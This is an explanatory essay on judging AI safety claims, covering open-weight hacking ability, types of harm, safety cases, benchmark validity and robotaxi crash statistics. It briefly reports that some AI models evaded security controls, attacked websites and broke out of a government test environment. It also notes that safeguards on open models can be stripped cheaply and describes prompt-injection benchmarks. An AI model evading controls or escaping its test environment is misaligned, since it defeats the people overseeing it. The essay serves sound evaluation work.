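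This difference arose when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, they compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off, although the public versions run with them on. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. The test compares the models fairly, but it understates Kimi K3's relative danger in the hands of an attacker, who would normally have access to the closed models only with their safeguards on.

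Someone who calls a *company* safe usually means that it takes care, for example by testing before release, publishing its policies and letting outsiders look. The evidence for such a claim is mostly documents, which the graders of the AI Safety Index also relied on. A careful process is different from a safe outcome. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod in a car. If the rod meets a safety standard, the car would be just as safe if nobody had written the standard, but using the rod without one would still be unwise. An evaluator can therefore treat a company's care as a reason to expect good results, but has to check the results separately.

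Mistral's remark about a handful of companies is about the direction society takes, so no test of a model could confirm or refute it. An evaluator would have to find out who sets the rules for the most widely used models, whether outsiders can overrule them, and whether the existence of open models changes either answer.

### From which harm?

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes accidents, misuse and structural risks. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is when people use a system unethically, most clearly out of malice. A structural risk arises when a technology changes the incentives and pressures on people, which can lead to harm even when the system works as designed and nobody misuses it.

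Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which some historians think helped to start the First World War. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. A country might escalate early in a crisis if it feared that better data analysis would let an enemy find its hidden missiles, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

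Each kind of harm needs its own evidence. Testers can check a claim about accidents by counting failures in ordinary use. To check a claim about misuse, they have to compare what hostile people achieve with and without the system. Claims about structural harm are harder to test because they concern the way many parties react to one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would fall much if one person behaved differently. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, the cause was probably not structural.

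A single accident can involve several categories of safety problem. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators had initially blamed the vision system, but testing that system alone would not have revealed the disabled brake or the reasons for disabling it.

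Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader places negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because either label requires the same evidence about what the company knew and ignored.

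The distinction between safety and security also depends on intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect random errors. A checksum does not protect against an enemy who alters the message, because the enemy can compute a new one to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

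Suppose one odd phrase in a million makes a hospital's chatbot reveal patient records. Testers who sample ordinary questions will probably never see this failure, and patients will seldom trigger it by chance, but an attacker who discovers such a phrase can trigger it every time. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore good evidence that the chatbot is safe from accidental leaks but poor evidence that it is secure against attackers.

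Misuse of an open-weight model doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security, because *AI Safety vs. AI Security* limits security to attacks on the AI system itself. A hacker who uses an open model to break into a bank intends the harm, but he attacks the bank's computers, and the model does exactly what he asked. An evaluator who sorts cases into these two categories could easily leave this one out of both.

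The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English translation may draw a distinction that the speaker did not. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that an official of China's economic planning agency said the country intends to embed security measures in AI development. If the official's word was *anquan*, "safety measures" would be an equally good translation. A reader can't tell from either version whether to look for fewer malfunctions or for better defences against attackers. Asking which harm the official had in mind avoids the ambiguous word in both languages.

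In the open-weight dispute, Moonshot's cuts address misuse by hackers. Mistral's statement is about concentrated power, a structural harm. The House chairmen name several harms, including freely available hacking ability and the influence of developers who answer to Beijing. But they emphasize dependence, and in the title of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announcement, the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get US companies "addicted". In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the chairmen vague about the specific security risks to firms that use the models. He thinks the bigger danger is that American developers will lose the market.

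### For whom?

A safeguard may protect someone other than the people at risk. According to Uren, the delivery company DoorDash told the House investigators that it treats everything that goes into or comes out of a Chinese model as untrusted, verifies the model files and uses several overlapping guardrails. These precautions protect DoorDash and its customers, but not a company that a hacker attacks with another copy of the same model.

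Hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in September and October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks' own choice of AI supplier could not have protected them from that attack. A survey of satisfied business users would show very little about the risk to victims of other people's AI use.

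Mistral's point about controls concerns the businesses that deploy its models and, indirectly, their customers. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports Moonshot's argument that open models also benefit defenders by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The same release could thus make one hospital safer, because its staff use the model to find and repair flaws, and another less safe, because only attackers examine its software, a difference that an average over both would hide.

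### Under which conditions?

Engineers assess a self-driving car for a stated range of roads, speed limits and weather, which they call its operational design domain. Habli wants a wider description for AI that also covers the surrounding software and hardware, the physical environment, the people who work with the system, and the social setting, such as a hospital that relies on AI because it is short of staff. A diagnostic program might be safe when a doctor has ten minutes to check each result but unsafe when she has only one.

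Moonshot's hacking test had specific conditions too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the compiled program. It had three attempts to make the program run code the tester had chosen, with the usual protections switched on. A hacker would find the task harder without the source code or the hint and easier with a thousand attempts, so the 81% is not the chance that a real-world attack succeeds.

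Hardware is another condition. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the model's files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, both far too large for a home computer. Anyone may download the model, but running it takes a small data centre or the money to rent one.

Attackers with that much money can also change the model. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from a leading open model by the Chinese developer Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Moonshot took a somewhat different approach and kept its model from learning from hacking material, so there is no safeguard on that knowledge to remove. But an attacker could try to add the material through further training. The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot released it, and a claim about determined attackers would need a test of retrained copies.

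Mistral says businesses can build in the controls their setting requires, so its claim about safe use depends on their doing so. To judge the safety of open models in actual use, an evaluator would need to know how many businesses add suitable controls and how well those controls work.

### By which standard?

If "safe" means free of risk, one counterexample refutes the claim, and no finite number of tests can prove it. If it means that the risk is tolerable, the evaluator needs to know the threshold and who set it. If it means safer than an alternative, the evaluator needs to know which alternative and to give both the same test. In every case, the claim can be checked only if the speaker would accept some possible result as a failure.

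Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the comparative standard for open models. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. This makes the choice of alternative decisive, as Moonshot's own test shows. Constantin and ITHome report these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved | K3.1 Pro (81.0%) is |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | less capable |
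| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | slightly less capable |
| GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open model | 57.1% | more capable |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | far more capable |

To find out whether removing the data worked, the evaluator should compare the released model with the version trained without the cuts. The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four in five. To find out whether the release gave hackers something new, the evaluator should compare it with the best open model they already had. On this test that was DeepSeek's, so K3.1 Pro added little or nothing. A customer who hears that the new model is safer than the old one should compare it with Kimi K3, which could do far less damage.

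Moonshot chose yet another comparison, the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", which includes closed models. It aims not to advance that frontier. On ExploitBench, another hacking test in ITHome's table, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, against 83, 91 and 100 for three closed American models. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Mythos 5 on one key benchmark, despite the missing data.

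This standard doesn't account for the fact that hackers can use open models more freely than closed ones, because the companies that run closed models can monitor requests and suspend accounts. It also sets no fixed limit on hacking ability. As closed models improve, a developer that always stays just behind them could release open models with any level of hacking ability and still keep its promise.

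### Over what period?

Marginal risk can change quickly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor described it as low for open models that find software flaws automatically and substantial for those that make fake intimate images. Their assessment of hacking no longer applies. By September 2026 an American developer was reporting that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

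The period a safety claim covers matters especially for open weights because nobody can recall them, whereas a company that runs a closed model can repair a safeguard after release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, and still called their growing hacking ability "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Maier adds that Moonshot placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If that is true on the day of release, hackers gained no new maximum ability that day, but they could still do damage with their copies over the next five years, and how much may depend on how well defenders use the time.

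The House chairmen are looking years ahead, so low prices in 2026 are weak evidence against their forecast. They compare Chinese AI with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a congressional committee warned against in 2012 and which later took a $5 billion programme to replace. They also report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. But a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing restricts access. This permanence makes misuse worse, but it also makes a sudden loss of supply less serious, because companies would mainly depend on China for future versions.

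### Which statements conflict

With the missing details filled in, the three parties are making at least four claims:

- *Mistral:* where businesses add suitable controls and outsiders examine the models, open weights leave society less exposed to the decisions of a few companies than closed models alone would.
- *Moonshot:* on the day of its release, K3.1 Pro gave hackers no ability beyond that of closed models already in public use.
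- *The chairmen, on dependence:* over the coming years, wide use of Chinese models will leave American businesses and public services reliant on suppliers who answer to Beijing.
- *The chairmen, on hacking:* Chinese developers are putting powerful hacking ability into anyone's hands, in models whose safeguards an attacker can cheaply remove.

Mistral's claim doesn't conflict with Moonshot's or with the chairmen's claim about dependence. Mistral and the chairmen both express a fear of relying on too few suppliers. On dependence, the chairmen object to where the models come from. They don't oppose open weights in general, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an American open-weight initiative among their recommendations.

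Moonshot and the chairmen can also both be right about hacking, because a model can be less capable than the best closed models and still make serious attacks possible for many more people. They disagree about which standard to apply. Moonshot considers it enough for a model to stay behind the frontier, while the chairmen are alarmed by the level of ability that anyone can download. The underlying factual question is whether the spread of such models helps defenders more than attackers, and neither side's figures show whether it does.

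The sharpest conflict is between the chairmen's own aims. An attacker could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model as well as a Chinese one. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but it would also give attackers another model to modify and use for hacking, unless its developers kept its hacking ability low. Anyone who shares both Mistral's worry and the chairmen's worry about hackers has to decide how much misuse to accept in exchange for less concentrated power, and can't settle that by measuring the models.

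The question of whether open-weight models are safer has no single answer. An evaluator can say that Moonshot's cuts reduced its model's measured hacking ability by about a tenth, but that the model remained much better at hacking than its predecessor. Mistral's claim about power is plausible, but its statement to Axios contains no evidence on how many deployers add controls or how much influence open models take from the large companies.

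### Which distinctions are worth drawing

An evaluator could draw endless distinctions between claims. A distinction is worth keeping if moving a claim from one side to the other changes the evidence required or the verdict. The distinction between a model and a system meets this test because it determines whether the tester leaves the safeguards on. The distinction between safety and security also meets it, because random sampling is the right way to test safety, while testing security requires a determined attacker.

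The popular division between near-term and long-term risks often fails. Biased hiring software, usually classed as a near-term risk, can affect a rejected applicant for decades, and loss of control over AI, usually classed as long-term, already has incidents to study. Ding and Anderson report that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI evaded security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, and that Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment. Investigators can examine such events much as they examine a biased program, using logs and repeated trials.

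Whether anyone has observed the harm usually matters more than when it might happen. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for human extinction, so claims about it must rest on indirect evidence such as smaller incidents, tests of the abilities involved and arguments about how those abilities would combine. Timing does matter when the system doesn't exist yet, because no one can test it, but the questions about what is safe and over what period already cover that.

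The distinction between technical and social problems fails in a similar way. The Uber crash involved a disabled brake and a group of engineers worried about their jobs, so an investigator needed both the car's data and the engineers' testimony, whether he called the problem technical or social. Bias is a social harm that auditors often measure technically, by comparing error rates. The distinction is useful in a few cases. If two taxi firms use identical cars and software on similar roads, and one has five times as many crashes, the evaluator has good reason to stop testing the software and look at how the firms are run.

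### What a safety case adds

It is much harder to leave the six questions unanswered in a safety case than in a press release, because every piece of evidence in a safety case has to support a stated claim. Habli values safety cases because they make reasoning explicit, so reviewers can ask whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the assumptions hold, for whom and under what conditions. Safety cases also express a degree of confidence, since freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain.

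Take an invented hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines after they go home. A very small safety case might look like this:

- *Top-level claim:* during 2027, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the chatbot's answers will contain a dosing error that could seriously injure an adult patient.
- *Context:* the claim covers version 4 of the chatbot with its filters on, patients who write in English or Spanish, and medicines on the hospital's own list. The hospital's safety board set the threshold after consulting patients.
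- *Argument:* the chatbot seldom makes such errors, and it passes questions about unlisted medicines to a pharmacist.
- *Evidence:* pharmacists checked its answers to 6,000 real patient questions and found no dangerous dosing error. In a separate trial it passed on every question about an unlisted medicine.
- *Assumptions:* patients in 2027 will ask similar questions, and the supplier will not change the model without telling the hospital.

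The top-level claim covers accidents but not stolen records, so a hospital that worries about hackers needs a separate claim with its own evidence. The top-level claim is also about the product in use, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough to support it.

A reviewer can now check the arithmetic. When testers find no failures in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 6,000 questions that is 1 in 2,000, which is within the threshold. But if only 300 of the questions were in Spanish, the same calculation supports only a rate below 1 in 100 for patients who write in Spanish, ten times the threshold. The chatbot may be as accurate in Spanish, but the hospital hasn't shown that it is. The hospital could test another 2,700 Spanish questions, or narrow the claim to English and send everyone else to a pharmacist.

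## Checking that the evidence measures the sense claimed

The hospital's pharmacists counted dangerous dosing errors, which is what its claim was about. Published safety figures seldom match the claims they support that closely. A figure can be accurate and still measure something other than what was claimed. For example, a developer might say that its model is safe and report how many hostile requests the model refused, or say that its car is safer than a human driver and report how often an airbag went off.

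### From a word to a number

Political scientists faced this problem long before AI companies did, because "democracy" is as hard to measure as "safety". In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier described measurement as having four levels. The first is the background concept, meaning everything people associate with a word. The researcher narrows this to one explicit definition, then chooses an indicator, which is something observable that ought to vary with the defined concept. Applying the indicator to a case gives a score. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach later applied the social scientists' theory of measurement to computer systems, mainly to examine claims that the systems were fair.

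Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a four-level framework of this sort for generative AI. One advantage they see is that it lets people outside the field join the argument about the definition. At present, that argument often doesn't happen. According to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the test.

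Suppose a supplier says that its chatbot is safe because it refuses 96% of harmful requests. The claim can fail at any of these steps:

- *From the word to a definition.* The supplier takes "safe" to mean that the chatbot gives no usable help to someone planning a crime. A hospital worried about dosing errors learns nothing from the 96%, however good the rest of the work is.
- *From the definition to an indicator.* Testers send 500 openly criminal requests and count the refusals. A real criminal may hide his purpose, and a chatbot may refuse and then help anyway.
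- *From the indicator to a score.* The testers use a program that looks for the word "sorry". It counts "Sorry to hear about your boss, here is how to get into his email" as a refusal.
- *From the score back to the claim.* Even a faultless 96% describes single attempts. If each rewording of a request had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one time in three.

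Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept its users want to measure. Evaluators can read the test questions to see whether they cover the whole concept. They can also compare the scores with those from other tests. The scores should agree with scores from tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less well with scores from tests of different things (discriminant validity). For example, a new thermometer's readings should agree more closely with an old thermometer's than with a barometer's. Evaluators can also check whether the scores predict an outcome that people care about, such as injuries.

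A test can be reliable without measuring the sense of safety claimed, just as a bathroom scale can give the same reading every time you step on it without measuring height.

### The capability problem

The standard evidence that a language model is safe is a benchmark, a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general capability.

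They first collected scores for 26 chat models of the time on 12 tests of ordinary abilities, such as school mathematics, answering medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's value on this combination was its capability score.

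Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 (or 100%) when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers it from 1 to 0.8. They adjusted every score so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations under 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

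| Benchmark | What it is for | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | experiments on supervising strong models, using questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
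| TAP | resisting prompts that another model writes to get round safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Roughly half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A company could raise its score on those just by training a bigger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this safetywashing. The more capable models in the table were also more sycophantic and showed more knowledge of weapons, which is evidence against the hope that greater capability will be enough to make models safe.

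Tests that share a label can correlate differently with capability. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, and more capable models can. MACHIAVELLI, another ethics benchmark, records how a model behaves when playing text adventure games, and its scores had a −49.9% correlation with capability.

The scoring formula alone can also determine whether a test measures the property claimed. For example, a model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, adds two terms: the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence scores 0 on the first term, but 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the second. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 85% confidence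 is ten points off, yet its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. The second model is worse calibrated but gets a better score because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure that keeps only the first term correlated at 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and proposed defining AI safety research as a set of goals empirically separable from general progress. They also concluded that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from imagined future risks to present research problems, is a counterproductive guide for the field. The correlations show that verbal arguments predict benchmark behaviour poorly, but they don't establish that alignment theory is counterproductive, because much of it is about systems that no benchmark of 2024 tested.

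### Tracking capability and still measuring safety

One objection is that some safety does come from capability. A more capable chatbot probably makes fewer dosing errors, so scores on a good test of dosing errors would correlate strongly with general ability, and patients would still be safer with the higher-scoring model. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that if a property improves anyway as models grow, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that persist.

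That is good advice about research priorities, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know which one is safer for its patients. A test that tracks capability can support the claim "version 5 is safer for our patients than version 4". To support the claim "our safety research made version 5 safer", the company would also need to test an equally capable version made without the research. The correlation between test scores and capability therefore matters mostly when deciding who deserves credit for an improvement.

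A low correlation is no recommendation either. A benchmark that assigned its scores by rolling dice would be wonderfully independent of capability.

An evaluator has to look at a benchmark's items, as well as its correlation with capability, to find out what it measures. For example, each item in BBQ, the best-known test of bias in language models, describes two people and asks a question such as which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that names the older person is relying on a stereotype. In the other version, the text contains the answer, and the model mainly has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −37.3% for the ambiguous items and 76.8% for the others. BBQ included the unambiguous items for contrast, but developers reported them as evidence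 of safety.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, confirmed the problem on a larger and newer collection of 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. The bias result in those releases may therefore measure reading ability instead of bias.

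### Whether safety tests agree with each other

Two benchmarks that measure safety in the same sense should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues sorted 39 safety benchmarks into seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently.

Weak correlations between tests with the same label can mean that some of the tests are bad, or that their makers had different but legitimate ideas of, say, bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the correlations. They also used broad labels, grouping a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" with a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection", because the original papers described their aims so loosely. Whatever the cause, a buyer who reads that a model did well on "a bias benchmark" can't assume it would do well on another.

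*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web browsers. It covers four agent-safety benchmarks, run on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether the model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether the model follows instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes.

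A developer who chooses a model by its score on one safety benchmark can end up with a model that ranks at the bottom on another. Of the eighteen models that completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89 out of 1. But it came second to last on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

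Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, since they test different behaviour. A score can be valid for one use and worthless for another. AgentHarm's figure for completed harm is a fair measure of what a model did in the test, for example, but it leaves out whether the model refused. A model that tries to commit fraud and bungles it scores as well as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B was also among the weakest models on a graduate-level science test, so it may have been safe partly through incompetence. (Somebody who gave it better tools might then get a nasty surprise.)

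R-Judge has a different weakness, in its scoring rule. The headline score is F1, which combines recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches, with precision, the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, so it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored below that F1, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. o3-mini, the model best at recognising harmless records, beat the constant answer by only 0.012. Testing a trivial strategy takes a minute and would expose this kind of flaw in many safety tests, including those that a model can pass by refusing everything.

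Benchmarks agree more closely when they target the same behaviour. After adjustment for general knowledge, models' safety scores on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with their safety scores on a separate test of harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. The sample included only 19 models, so the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

Small samples are a problem for all such studies. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the ability to recognise harmless records across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, and their strongest correlations are too high to be flukes of this kind, but the borderline ones deserve less trust.

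### When a model does the grading

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers because human grading is slow and expensive. AgentHarm uses a small OpenAI model this way. The grading prompt may use the word "safe" without defining it, and the grades then depend on whichever definition the model applies.

Suppose a patient writes that she has taken too many painkillers, and the chatbot tells her to consult a doctor at her next appointment. The answer contains no harmful advice, but it leaves her without help in an emergency. Suppose also that a test of 1,000 answers has 850 good ones, 30 with dangerous advice and 120 evasions like this. The score is 97% if the grader takes "safe" to mean "contains no harmful advice", but 85% if the grader takes it to mean "leaves the patient no worse off than good advice would". Both readings are legitimate, and nobody can tell from the published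 score which one the grader used.

Human graders face the same ambiguity, but they tend to disagree, which is a sign that the instructions need work. A single model can apply one reading to every answer very consistently, so it may look more reliable than the humans.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, and Making Science Public summarises the three levels of risk it creates. People lose the chance to deliberate about a disputed term, they act on a distorted version of it, and over time the shared vocabulary changes. In the painkiller example, nobody would have discussed whether evasion is safe, the hospital would buy the chatbot with the 97% result, and other developers would train their models to evade. After a few years, the industry might use "safe" to mean evasive.

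Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same design, such as the same task structure or score format, sometimes ranked models more similarly than benchmarks for the same concept did. Some apparent agreement about safety may therefore come from shared test design, which is another reason to look closely at graders.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by replacing the word "safe" in the grader's instructions with the defined concept, and by asking about harmful advice and missing help separately. It also helps to have nurses and patients grade a sample by hand. If they disagree with one another on cases that the grader scores consistently, the grader's scores depend on a judgment about safety that someone should make openly.

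### Safer than a human driver

Companies that say their cars are safer than human drivers have to choose which crashes, roads and human drivers to include in the comparison, even though a crash count seems more reliable than a chatbot score.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, runs cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla makes separate claims about FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the owner watches and stays responsible, and about its own small fleet of driverless robotaxis. The latest figures come from Waymo and from two reports of what Tesla published in October 2026, Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*.

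| | Waymo | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 9.48 billion in twelve months | 3.1 million, January to October 2026 |
| Roads | city streets, no freeways | all roads in North America | areas of six Texas and Florida cities |
| Main crashes counted | any injury, serious injury, airbag in any vehicle | airbag or other restraint deployed | injury, airbag, pedestrian or cyclist hit |
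| Human baseline | drivers in the same areas | estimated US average, and Teslas driven by hand | Tesla's estimate for the same distance |
| Headline | 82% fewer injury crashes | nine times fewer major collisions | zero injuries |

The FSD figures measure something somewhat different from the other two. They compare a person driving with the software to a person driving without it. The person can take over when the software makes a mistake, and any crash this prevents counts in the software's favour. Nine billion supervised miles are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem that the software alone would drive better than a human.

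### What changing the baseline does

Tesla's report gives three human baselines, and FSD has the nine-fold advantage over only one of them. Teslas with FSD engaged averaged 6,006,200 miles per major collision.

| Compared with | Miles per major collision | FSD better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,164 | 9.1 |
| Teslas driven by hand, no active safety features | 845,915 | 7.1 |
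| Teslas driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 |

The active safety features include automatic emergency braking, which many new cars of any make have. The bottom row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to switch FSD on in a modern Tesla.

The two sides of the comparison in the top row cover different kinds of crash. Tesla says in its methodology that it estimates the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters (2026) had a former federal statistician redo an earlier Tesla claim of a ten-fold advantage using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell to about three-fold. If the same correction holds for the October figures, their nine-fold advantage also falls to roughly three-fold.

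Tesla argues that the towing sample comes closest in severity to its own major collisions, since most crashes in the other large federal database involve only property damage. But Reuters found that the towing data also recorded airbag deployments, so Tesla could have counted those.

Even the corrected comparison leaves differences in the cars, how crashes are counted, and where the system is used. Reuters puts the average Tesla at 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle at 12.8. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on in the last five seconds, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. Owners also decide when to use the system and often choose easier roads.

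A driving system can look safer than human drivers only because it is used more on safer roads. A system might be exactly as good as a human, with 0.3 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.5 in cities. If its owners use it for 60% highway and 40% city driving, its rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.78 collisions per million miles. If their driving by hand is 30% highway and 70% city, their own rate is 1.14, so the system looks almost one and a half times as safe as they are. The 60% figure is plausible, since Tesla Mag reports that about 6.6 billion of FSD's 16.7 billion miles to date were in cities.

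Separating the results by road type deals with part of this. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, FSD had 69% fewer major collisions than hand-driven Teslas with active safety features on main roads, 50% fewer on larger city streets and 40% fewer on local ones. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla FSD, incidenti 4,1 volte inferiori* gives 45% for highways. In the 2025 data, then, hand-driven Teslas had about 1.7 to 3.2 times as many major collisions as FSD, and FSD's advantage was smallest on local streets, where children are most likely to run out. *Article 39* also says that Tesla couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations rather than proof of cause. This claim is much more careful than the one on Tesla's sales pages and fits the evidence better.

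Tesla's nine-fold figure depends heavily on its baseline. Waymo's results change with the baseline too, but they hold up better:

- *Which airbag.* Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were 82% rarer than for human drivers, a factor of about 5.5. If only airbags in the Waymo count, the reduction is 95%, a factor of 22. Rear-end collisions make up the largest group of Waymo's remaining airbag crashes. Waymo gives the less flattering number more prominence.
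- *Which city.* Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be about 3 times better than the first and 10 times better than the second. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its cars actually drive.
- *Unreported crashes.* Police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards, to 3.77. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from a factor of 5.6 to 3.8.
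- *Crashes or cars.* In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *vehicles* in crashes, because most crashes involve more than one. A company counts its own crashed cars, so it needs the second figure. With the first, a fleet of average drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous as the average driver.

Choosing which outcomes to report also leaves room for selection. In June 2025, Waymo refocused its site on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). There is a good reason for this, because companies like Waymo must report every scrape while human drivers don't. A sceptic could still call it picking the best numbers, but the minor crashes remain in the data that anyone can download.

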